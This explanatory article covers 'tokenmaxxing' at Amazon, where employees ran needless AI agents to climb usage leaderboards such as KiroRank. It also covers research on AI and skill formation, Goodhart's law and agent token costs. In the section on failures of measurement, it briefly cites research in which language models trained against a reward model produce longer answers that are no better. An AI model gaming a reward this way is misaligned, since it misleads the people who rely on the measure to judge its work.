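Vogels describes a similar project in more detail in *A return to two-pizza culture*, on All Things Distributed. In late January 2026, a few Amazon scientists met to discuss software for coordinating agents. One of them, Thomas Delteil, used Kiro to build the first prototype of Amazon Quick desktop, an AI assistant, in one night. Within hours of his demonstration, colleagues had taken charge of its main parts. Hundreds of thousands of people now use the product daily, and several hundred employees work on it.

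Vogels uses the case to revise Amazon's habit of writing a press release and other documents before building anything. When a team understands the customer's problem but is unsure of the solution, he now recommends building a prototype first and writing the document afterwards. This fits Brooker's method, in which the specification changes as the team learns. Vogels still wants a person to write the document, because writing exposes gaps in the writer's thinking.

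The Quick team's product manager credited the team's pace to a small group of senior people whom the company trusted to make decisions. They had developed their judgement before agents could write most of the code. Engineers who start their careers with agents may have fewer chances to develop theirs.

### Does delegating code weaken judgement?

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, tested this directly. The researchers asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished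 the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The sample was small. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the result may not last. Participants used a chat assistant rather than an agent that works alone for hours. Some AI users did well, especially those who asked for explanations as well as code, but the researchers did not assign people to use the assistant that way, so those participants may have been keener to learn.

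*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found a similar problem with coding agents, which raised productivity but reduced understanding. Researchers asked people questions about the code they had just produced, then had them extend it without an agent. Novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well, so a manager looking only at the finished work could not have told the two groups apart.

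In the follow-up task, however, people who had used an agent extended their code about as accurately as those who had not, because the agent's better starting code made up for their weaker understanding. This partly supports Brooker's position, since developers may not need to understand good code as well to take it over. Participants also understood more when agents wrote simpler code, so toolmakers could reduce part of the problem.

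How people use AI seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help available, then without it again. Those who put more independent effort into the middle stage improved more. Once the researchers controlled for that effort and initial ability, the number of requests for help made no clear difference. Solving logic puzzles differs from writing software, but the finding suggests token counts would be a poor guide to whether an engineer is learning.

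*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, offers similar evidence. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The researchers inferred AI use from practice records rather than assigning it, so they could not show that AI caused the difference.

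Junior developers also worry about learning less. Most of those interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described learning through AI as shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about business rules and the design of the whole system. A Renaissance developer most needs to understand these subjects, so AI may leave more time for useful conversations, though it also removes some of the practice that prepares people for them.

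None of these studies measured whether years of delegation make engineers worse at writing specifications or noticing that a product is wrong for its customers. An engineer might forget the details of a library without losing that judgement, much as most programmers today manage without reading assembly. But Vogels, who learned assembly as a student, says it was important to him to know how a loop in a higher-level language turned into machine code. The risk is probably greatest for beginners, who have less experience to help them when an agent produces something plausible but wrong.

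Amazon's usage figures would not reveal such a loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly capture people applying skills they already have, not forming new ones. The paper says current measurements could miss a large-scale erosion of learning by AI, but does not conclude that one is happening. To check, managers could occasionally ask engineers to explain or extend an agent's code without its help.

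## How did tokenmaxxing arise at Amazon?

Amazon started collecting AI usage figures during a campaign to get its staff to use AI, which began with an email from the chief executive in June 2025. Less than a year later, the company had a target for weekly use and internal leaderboards where employees could compare token counts, and some employees were giving AI agents pointless work to raise their counts.

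### From encouragement to a target

On 17 June 2025 Andy Jassy emailed Amazon's whole corporate staff about generative AI. He told them to take training courses, join their teams' brainstorms and "use and experiment with AI whenever you can". He set no quota, but he predicted in the same email that the corporate workforce would shrink, and he asked people to find ways to "get more done with scrappier teams".

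Del Rey (2025), in *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*, thought it likely that some parts of the company were resisting AI and that Jassy wanted to push them publicly. Anyone who took both halves of the email seriously had a reason to be seen using AI, whether or not it helped with their work.

Amazon then tried to steer its engineers towards Kiro, the coding tool it had released in July 2025. That October it marked OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). In November two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed an internal memo that made Kiro the recommended tool. They told engineers that Amazon did not plan to support more third-party tools and that it used engineers' feedback to improve its products. Amazon therefore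 had a commercial reason to want its engineers to use Kiro, besides any hope that it would help them work faster.

The company also made weekly AI use a target, which it wanted over 80% of developers to meet. It is unclear exactly when it did so. Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, which cites the Financial Times, describes the requirement as using AI for coding tasks at least once a week.

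That low bar alone gives nobody a reason to run up tokens. The incentive came from the leaderboards and from a belief among staff that managers were looking at the totals.

Amazon later relaxed its policy on outside tools. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that about half a year after the November memo, the company gave engineers access to Anthropic's Claude Code, with Codex due a week later. Developers had complained about the restrictions, and some found it awkward to promote Claude Code to AWS customers when they could not use it at work. An Amazon spokesperson said at the time that 83% of the company's engineers were using Kiro. The figure was given without a time period, but if it meant weekly use, Amazon had already passed its target with Kiro alone.

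### What Amazon tracked

Two people familiar with the tracking told The Information that Amazon used an internal system called Clarity to record how often employees used AI tools. Clarity also records other information about employees, including their office attendance. Employees who knew this could easily have seen the AI figures as another check on their conduct, even if Amazon collected the figures for another purpose.

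Amazon's retail division, Stores, set goals for whole teams. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026) said the division had gained most when its engineers used AI throughout software development instead of adding it at the end. She said these results had informed "the ambitious goals we've set for some Stores engineering teams in 2026".

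People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* describes the goals in an internal document that Business Insider reported on in April 2026. Amazon's Stores division was guiding more than 2,100 engineering teams towards "AI-native" ways of working. About 60% had adopted them by February, and the division wanted 80%, or roughly 420 more teams. This target is for the share of teams in one division and is separate from the target for individual developers.

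Stores also expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold. The S-Team, Amazon's most senior group of executives, followed their progress. To become ten times as fast, Marc Brooker's example team, which spends 30% of its time on overhead, would have to code instantly and also cut the overhead by two-thirds.

Shopifreaks lists the main measures that Stores used:

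- weekly deployments per engineer, which show how often new software goes live;
- monthly active users of the AI tools;
- net promoter scores, a survey measure of how willing people are to recommend a product;
- "Value Deriving Events", which count how often engineers generate something with an AI tool or give feedback through one.

Despite its name, a Value Deriving Event shows only that somebody used the tool. An engineer who generated ten useless drafts could record ten such events.

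The Stores document warned of this kind of problem before the first press reports of tokenmaxxing among Amazon's staff. It cited Goodhart's law and urged teams to balance measurement with meaningful outcomes, but it also told managers to "set clear adoption and engagement targets". Its safeguard was to track access to the tools, actual use and employees' opinions together. Including opinions was useful because it would reveal teams that used a tool constantly but disliked it. But access and usage figures, even combined, can't show whether the use was worthwhile.

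The division's approach to AI also rested on six "tenets", which Business Insider published:

- **Delivery first, cost second.** Build something that works, then reduce the cost of the computing.
- **AI-native is not AI-exclusive.** Use whatever solves the problem best, which will not always be AI.
- **Cutting edge, not bleeding edge.** Do without some of the newest improvements, and switch only when the benefits outweigh the costs.
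- **With you, not for you.** Teams that join a pilot have to bring their own expertise and time.
- **Not all preferences are requirements.** Design for hundreds of teams, even if a few do not get everything they want.
- **No black boxes.** Keep every system understandable and traceable, even if that means giving up some performance or savings.

The second tenet is in line with the later October memo, in which Amazon's engineering leaders accept that AI does not help with every task. The first is harder to reconcile with later events, because cost was the main complaint when Amazon turned against tokenmaxxing a month later. The references to "our pilots" and "your area" suggest that the tenets were written for a central group that builds AI systems for other teams. Such a group can reasonably leave cost for later while it finds out what works, but this approach is riskier across thousands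 of engineers who do not pay for their own tokens.

According to People Matters, engineers in Stores complained about the campaign's centrally driven mandates, unclear measures of success, overlapping tools and the work of reporting their own progress. Amazon responded by giving teams more freedom to choose tools and by replacing the manual reports with automatic tracking. Automatic tracking saved engineers some paperwork, but it may also have given the company less information. An engineer can explain in a report that an agent wasted an afternoon, whereas an automatic count of usage would record that afternoon as activity.

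### MeshClaw and the needless tasks

On 12 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were automating unnecessary work to increase their token counts. They were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool that Amazon had begun to roll out only weeks before. National Technology News' *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary tasks' to inflate token use* explains that OpenClaw, a popular program for creating AI agents, inspired MeshClaw. Employees can use MeshClaw to create agents that sort email, work in the messaging app Slack or start code deployments.

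A tool like this makes padding easy because an agent can keep using tokens unattended, while someone who has to type every question can waste only so many in a day. Suppose an employee tells an agent to re-sort an inbox every ten minutes and each pass uses 5,000 tokens. Its 144 passes a day will use 720,000 tokens, nearly three times what the agent in the earlier example used to fix the postcode fault. Very little of the sorting will be useful, since few new messages arrive in most ten-minute periods.

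One employee told the Financial Times, "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Another said that tracking "creates perverse incentives" and that some colleagues were very competitive about it.

Amazon had told staff the leaderboards would not count in performance evaluations, and a person familiar with the matter said the company discouraged managers from judging performance by token use. Several employees did not believe this, and one said, "Managers are looking at it." Roytburg said it was unclear whether high usage earned anyone at Amazon much more than "brownie points".

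The assurance could have been sincere and still failed. An employee who suspects that a manager looks at the numbers loses nothing by raising them, because Amazon pays for the tokens, while a low number might lead to an awkward conversation. So even someone who thinks the assurance is probably true has a reason to pad their numbers.

Amazon had recently stopped posting team-wide statistics internally and now let only employees themselves and their managers see the figures. This made it harder for colleagues to compete with one another, but it did little for employees worried about their managers, who could still see the figures.

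Amazon defended the tool in its reply. Retail Gazette's *Amazon staff reportedly use internal AI tool to inflate usage metrics* quotes the company as saying that MeshClaw let "thousands of Amazonians" automate repetitive tasks each day and was one example of how Amazon was "empowering teams" to try AI. That may well be true even if some of those tasks were pointless.

Some employees also worried about security, because an agent acting on a person's behalf can make mistakes or do things nobody intended. Padding wastes money, and it adds to this risk when it involves running needless agents with permission to send messages or deploy code.

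### KiroRank

A group of employees built KiroRank, one of several internal dashboards. Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* says it scored staff on their activity in Kiro, while other reports say it ranked them by tokens. Amazon has not published the formula.

The leaderboard was linked to PhoneTool, Amazon's staff directory. Employees could earn PhoneTool awards, badges that appear beside a person's name, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). Colleagues could therefore see someone's heavy AI use when they looked that person up.

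Some employees climbed the ranking by having agents perform unnecessary actions. In the last week of May 2026, Treadwell, who had co-signed the memo recommending Kiro six months earlier, told staff that the leaderboard's creators had "good intentions". But he said the leaderboard had raised Amazon's costs because people were padding their token use.

He told them, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*, he asked them to use it to innovate and to solve problems for customers and the business. He also said he wanted people to stop focusing on usage and to build better products.

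The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* called the timing awkward, since Amazon still had its target of more than 80% weekly use. Treadwell was asking staff to care less about usage while developers still had a usage target to meet. A developer could meet that target with modest, sensible use, but employees could reasonably have wondered which message mattered more. Amazon did begin to rely on another measure, normalized deployments, based on software releases instead of tokens.

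The Miami Herald dates the closure to 29 May. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard*, reported it the same day and placed Treadwell's message earlier that week. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) has caused some confusion by putting 4 June, the date of the article, at the start of the sentence announcing the closure.

### What workers said, and how Amazon replied

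404 Media, a technology news site, has the most detailed accounts from employees. Amazon said in an internal announcement that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of making people aware of what AI could do for development work. Several employees suspected other reasons, namely that it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. One told the site, as quoted by Tech Newsday, "my theory is that management wants to crack down on incentivizing overconsumption".

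Treadwell's remarks about cost support that theory, although the official reason could also be true. A leaderboard that attracts people to a new tool becomes less useful once most of them have tried the tool, but its costs continue.

Some of the employees admitted to cheating. One said they had started after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. This employee explained that workers could automate prompts to generate large amounts of activity unrelated to their jobs. Mediaweek notes that 404 Media withheld the exact methods to protect the people involved.

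These are stronger evidence than the MeshClaw accounts, in which employees mostly described what their colleagues were doing. If the story about the review is accurate, at least one manager treated low AI use as a fault in an employee's performance. The manager could have done so without consulting KiroRank, since managers could see usage statistics elsewhere. Amazon could therefore have kept its promise that the leaderboards would not count in evaluations, and the employee would still have had a good reason to raise their usage numbers.

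Enjoyment was a motive as well as fear. The same employee said that working out how to maximise the activity was "the most fun I've had at work". Another worker said that many of the comments under the closure announcement were requests to bring the leaderboard back. Programmers tend to enjoy automating things and beating one another's scores, and KiroRank let them do both, with Amazon covering the cost.

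Other employees were unimpressed with the tools themselves. 404 Media's *Sloppenheimer* describes a Slack channel where staff shared jokes about Amazon's AI and called its output "slop". People who think a tool is poor but feel obliged to use it are likely candidates for tokenmaxxing, because they can meet the obligation by using it on unimportant tasks.

Amazon responded that a group of employees had created KiroRank to show how AI could speed up work, and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". The company called it a beta dashboard and said it "was not a formal or approved tool".

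No report suggests that senior leaders ordered the leaderboard or wanted anyone to waste tokens. But KiroRank let employees earn badges by running useless agents, whatever its creators intended. The leaderboard's informal status also explains only part of what happened, because Amazon itself set the 80% target and tracked AI use. Employees had also described padding their token counts with MeshClaw before the KiroRank story became public.

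Amazon also made a broader statement about tracking, which news outlets report differently. According to Mediaweek, the company said that it neither requires teams to use AI tools nor tracks their usage, but does measure token use to understand costs and efficiency. That is hard to reconcile with Clarity or the monitoring of more than 2,100 teams. Tech Newsday reports a narrower denial, that Amazon does not track employees' usage "as a performance metric". This fits the other evidence better, but is harder to check from outside because it depends on what managers do with figures they can already see.

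### How many people did it, and what did it cost?

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many employees padded their usage. The published accounts come from a few anonymous people, and a company with tens of thousands of software engineers could produce a handful of such stories even if the practice was rare. The employee who admitted cheating after a review believed that others were doing it too, but couldn't count them. But Treadwell thought the problem serious enough to raise with staff, which suggests it went beyond a few pranks.

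The cost is just as uncertain. Treadwell said the leaderboard had increased it, but the press reported no figure from him. The Miami Herald states that business value did not rise, but offers no measurement to support this. The padded tokens probably produced little of value, but other AI use at Amazon may have produced more, including some that KiroRank encouraged. For example, some people may have tried Kiro to earn a badge and then found it helpful.

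Amazon could use its own records to narrow the range, by comparing the token use of highly ranked employees before and after 29 May and checking what their agents had been doing. The comparison alone would mislead. Amazon opened Claude Code and Codex to its engineers at about the same time, so a fall in Kiro use might only mean that people had switched tools. Some honest users would also have cut back once there was no ranking to climb.

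It is also unclear how far these events led to the October memo. Tilo presents the revised role guideline as following the closure of KiroRank, and the leaders' warning about tokenmaxxing makes a connection very likely. But the leaders say they debated whether AI belonged in the guideline at all, and that question would have come up even without a leaderboard.

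## Why does rewarding token use backfire, and what does it cost?

Rewarding token use backfires because employees can raise their totals without doing anything useful, and the company pays for every token. Social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s, and agents have made it more expensive.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart made the observation now named after him in 1975, while writing about monetary policy. He wrote that a regular pattern in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people lean on it to control something (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Central banks had seen a fairly steady relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but it broke down when they tried to use it to control that amount. The better-known version, about a measure that becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn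 Strathern.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from his work on social programmes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently. Campbell wrote that the more people use a numerical indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, school tests can show what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching, but when teachers teach to the test, the results become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

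Goodhart's law predicts that Amazon's token counts will become less informative once people have a reason to raise them. Campbell's law, which is more worrying for an employer, predicts that the engineering will suffer too, for example because people spend time inventing work for agents.

### Two engineers and an idle agent

Suppose Ana and Ben each deliver four useful changes in a week, and each uses 10 million tokens on them. Ben also leaves an agent running on work that nobody needs, which uses another 40 million. Ben tops the token ranking with 50 million, although customers have gained the same from both engineers. He delivered 0.08 useful changes per million tokens, a fifth of Ana's 0.4.

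Ranking engineers by changes per token would expose Ben, but an engineer who avoided AI altogether would rank first, even if an agent could have done the work in half the time.

The example also helps explain how Amazon's engineering leaders can call their metrics "deeply flawed" and still say the metrics "correlate well" with the outputs that matter. This table uses invented numbers for a team of five engineers who use tokens honestly at first.

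| Engineer | Useful changes | Honest tokens (millions) | Tokens after one engineer pads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The correlation between honest token use and useful changes is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. From these figures, a manager could fairly say that token use tracks output. Then the least productive engineer runs an idle agent for 40 million tokens and becomes the heaviest user, and the correlation falls to about −0.6.

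Even in a department of 100 engineers, made up of 20 teams like this one, a single person who pads their token use by 40 million cuts the correlation from 0.8 to 0.36.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the harm is mild. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. An engineer can deliver only so much useful software in a week, but an idle agent can use a nearly unlimited number of tokens. Padding could therefore produce errors large and common enough to cause this negative correlation, and a leaderboard draws attention to the top scores, where those errors do the most harm.

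The leaders' correlation may still be sound, but that would not make token use safe to reward. Padding may have been rare, or the leaders may have relied partly on adoption, which is much harder for one person to distort because it cannot exceed 100%.

### Four ways for the measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of failure. Token counts are open to all of them:

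- Regressional failure happens because the measure and the goal don't match perfectly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The engineer with the most tokens may well be better than average, but probably also had a task that happened to use a lot of them.
- Extremal failure happens when people push a measure beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. If output rose as teams went from 1 million tokens a week to 10 million, that says little about what would happen at 500 million.
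- Causal failure happens when raising the measure does nothing for the goal, often because something else was driving both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on training language models, describes answers that are long because they are informative. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. In the same way, an ambitious project may raise both token use and output.
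- Adversarial failure happens when people manipulate the measure, or in the words of *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), "attempt to game the chosen proxy". Ben did this, and so did the employees who climbed KiroRank with pointless tasks.

Only adversarial failure requires bad faith. Even if Amazon caught every employee who padded their token count, the count would still be a poor target, because honest engineers would use AI where it does not help in order to meet it.

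These failures also need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* considers regressional failure the easiest to correct, because a manager can discount an extreme score. If token use and output are linearly related with a correlation of 0.8, an engineer whose token use is two standard deviations above average should have output about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Amazon could detect causal failure by giving randomly chosen teams a larger token budget and comparing their output with that of other teams. No fixed discount works against adversarial failure, because engineers who pad their token use control the size of the error.

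### The work that nobody counts

Engineers also review colleagues' code, help new staff, talk to customers and decide what to leave out of a product. This work doesn't necessarily use many tokens. In a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding easily measured tasks can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure.

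In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. The worker earns a fixed salary plus a bonus for measured results. The bonus makes the worker put more effort into the measured tasks and, if the tasks compete for the same time and attention, less into the unmeasured ones.

Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of the same amount of effort on the unmeasured one. Let s be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit on the measured task. A positive bonus is worthwhile only if

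B₁ > s × B₂.

Suppose an extra hour of writing code with AI is worth $60 to the company and an extra hour of checking it is worth $100. If each extra hour of writing takes half an hour away from checking, the company gains $60 and loses $50, so a small bonus makes sense. If it takes away a full hour, the company loses $40 on every extra hour of writing it encourages.

The loss can be much larger when each task is worth little without the other. If the value of a 40-hour week equals the hours spent writing multiplied by the hours spent checking, an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. Moving ten hours from checking to writing gives 30 × 10 = 300, and a week with no checking is worth nothing. An engineer on a flat salary who doesn't mind which task to do can follow the manager's advice and split the week evenly, but a bonus for writing gives that engineer a reason not to. Holmström and Milgrom used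 this kind of reasoning to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job.

Token use is a worse thing to reward than the measured tasks in most examples of this problem. A factory that pays by the piece at least gets more pieces, but a company that rewards token use is rewarding a cost, and B₁ is negative for every token an idle agent uses. Tokens also take engineers very little effort to produce, since setting a second agent running takes a minute, while making twice as many pieces is tiring.

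In the model, a badge, a place on a leaderboard or a belief that managers prefer heavy users can shift effort, as a cash bonus can. The shift will be smaller if people care less about the reward.

### Why agents use so many tokens

As in the postcode example, an agent resends the record of its work with every call. Token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the length of that record (*FlowPlan*, 2026).

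Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 tokens at each step and makes 40 calls. The first call contains 20,000 tokens and the last contains 98,000. In total the model reads

40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 800,000 + 1,560,000 = 2,360,000 tokens.

Only 98,000 of these tokens are new, and the other 96% are repeats. If the agent gets stuck and takes 80 steps, twice as many, the total more than triples to 7.92 million, because the repeated part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

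Real agents show the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on eight models 500 real software problems, with four attempts at each. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-step coding puzzle. Most of the cost came from input tokens, the text the model reads.

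The share of tokens used for input depends on how the agents work. *Tokenomics* (2026) studied a system in which several agents develop software together and found that 53.9% of tokens were input and the rest were the agents' answers and reasoning. Most of the cost came from reviewing and refining code after the first draft, so a high token count can be a sign of careful checking, which managers would want to encourage.

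High token use can also be a sign that an agent is lost. When Bai and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems none of them could solve than on problems all of them could, probably because they are bad at recognising when to stop.

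These findings show that token counts are a noisy measure even when everyone is honest. Across attempts at the same problem with the same model and instructions, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest. Difficulty explained only part of the variation. Among problems that experts thought would take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem in the group they thought would take over an hour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so an engineer could rise in a ranking just by switching models.

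Newer models may waste fewer tokens, and the researchers tested only one agent framework on one set of problems. They found that models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, with clear exceptions. Paying for more tokens can therefore sometimes produce better work, but the token count alone is not enough to tell when it has done so.

### What a run costs, and what caching saves

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of tokens. Anthropic's published price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At the input price, the 2.36 million input tokens in the 40-step run would cost $7.08.

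Prompt caching reduces this considerably. The provider stores the results of processing a piece of text so the model can reuse them on the next call. For Sonnet 4.5, storing text for five minutes cost $3.75 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, but reading it back cost only $0.30. Ideally, the provider charges the higher rate once for each new piece of text and the lower rate each time the agent sends it again.

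| Part of the run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching: all input | 2,360,000 | $3.00 | $7.08 |
| With caching: new text | 98,000 | $3.75 | $0.37 |
| With caching: repeated text | 2,262,000 | $0.30 | $0.68 |
| With caching: all input | 2,360,000 | | $1.05 |

Caching saves 85% here. If the model also writes 500 tokens at each step, its output adds $0.30, with or without caching. Newer models have different prices, but the saving will be about the same wherever a provider offers similar discounts. Even with caching, repeated text is the largest cost. Bai and colleagues found that this was true in every phase of the work when they analysed Sonnet 4.5's costs.

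The saving depends on making the next call before the stored text expires. If the agent starts a set of tests that takes 20 minutes, the text expires in the meantime and all of it must be paid for again. Near the end of the run, the next call would cost about 37 cents instead of 4.

*FlowPlan* points out that caching cuts the bill without reducing the number of tokens processed, so a token leaderboard is not even a reliable guide to spending. Ben's 40 million idle tokens would cost $120 at the full input price, but only about $18 if his agent used the cache as effectively as the agent in the table. If a thousand engineers did the same every week, the company would spend between $0.9 million and $6.2 million a year at these prices, depending on how well their agents used the cache.

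Those are list prices for outside customers, and Amazon's own costs may be quite different. It can run models on its own servers, which may make idle tokens cheaper. If those servers are full, though, each idle agent takes up capacity that Amazon could have sold.

Padding is only one way to overspend. Osmonbekov cites an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had not limited its employees' use. A spending cap would have prevented most of that, whether or not the employees' work was useful.

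### Why bills rise while prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

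The exact rate of price decline is uncertain. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on what the researchers measured. All of these estimates show a steep fall, so rising bills need another explanation.

One reason is that companies rarely keep buying the same quality. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's analysis tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price customers pay. Roodman and Bye find that prices drop fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level, so an engineering team that moves to the newest model every few months gives up the largest savings.

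Agents also use far more tokens than chat assistants. Bai and colleagues measured a 1,200-fold difference between an agent's task and a chat. If prices fell 13-fold a year, it would take almost three years to cancel that out. The true difference in cost is smaller, because many of the agent's extra tokens are cheap repeats, but it is still large enough to offset a good part of the fall in prices.

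Lower prices then encourage people to use AI for more things. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in more places. An engineer who wouldn't pay $10 to have an agent check every small change may pay 10 cents. If the price falls by 99% and the number of checks rises 200-fold, the bill doubles.

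Spending and capacity are growing despite lower prices. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. These figures don't measure token use, and Anthropic's spending probably includes training new models as well as running them for customers. Still, companies probably wouldn't expand this quickly if they expected falling prices to shrink the total bill.

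Prices may not keep falling at this rate either. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggested that part of the decline reflects AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. If so, a company that budgets for a 13-fold fall every year would face higher bills than it planned for when the subsidies end.

### Padded use and the demand for chips

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have together planned to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips, and they tell investors that customers take up new capacity as fast as they can install it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* raises the concern that these companies' own employees are part of that demand. Companies order processors, memory and electricity years in advance, based on data that includes employees' use alongside that of paying customers.

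The article separates adoption, which is likely to last, from intensity of use, which people can inflate. Developers who run idle agents to climb a leaderboard will stop when it closes, but those who have come to rely on an AI tool will probably still use it next year.

Padding could mislead planners because they project future demand from recent growth. Suppose use rises from 100 units to 140 in a year, and 10 of the extra 40 are padding. A planner who sees 40% growth and expects it to continue will prepare for 274 units by the end of the third year. If real demand grows by 30% a year, demand will reach only 220, so the planner will have built about 25% too much capacity.

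Padding on that scale is unlikely across the whole market. Roytburg reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to an internal leaderboard. That would cost about $27 million to $180 million a month at the Sonnet 4.5 prices above, depending on caching. If all four companies had that much internal use, it would cost $1.3 billion to $8.6 billion a year, or at most about 1% of their planned spending, and only part of it would be padding. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that he did not think these companies were an outsized source of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that he regarded most of that revenue as real economic activity.

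Amazon should be able to separate internal use from sales, since it knows which accounts belong to its staff. Investors and chip suppliers often see only totals, so they cannot do this as easily. They also have to allow for what Luria called "circular activity", in which technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers. Roytburg notes that a rise in Anthropic's value accounted for nearly half of Amazon's recently reported profits. Amazon therefore benefits when AI use looks strong, even if it never intended its employees to inflate the figures.

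### The case for usage targets

Luria criticized tokenmaxxing, but he also gave a good reason for rewarding use. People are set in their ways, he said, and most will not try something new without an incentive. An engineer with a deadline on Friday can sensibly put off learning a new tool until next week, but after a year of such delays may still not have tried it.

A target can overcome this. Suppose 30 engineers who have never used an agent each spend three hours learning because their company expects it. Half find it useless for their work and stop. The other 15 each save half an hour a week, so after 12 weeks they have saved the 90 hours the whole group spent learning, and any time saved after that is a gain. The company also learns where the tool does not help, provided that the people who stopped feel able to say so.

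A crude measure is often good enough at this stage. When half the staff have never opened a tool, a manager can learn a lot from seeing who has used one at all, and small errors in the count hardly matter. A careful measure of results might take a year to design, and by then the company could have missed most of the early benefit.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, recommended no limit on token use. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of the engineer's salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive. "It's like, this is easy money," he said. One engineer's results are a weak basis for a general rule, especially since the best engineer may get more out of an agent than a colleague with the same budget would.

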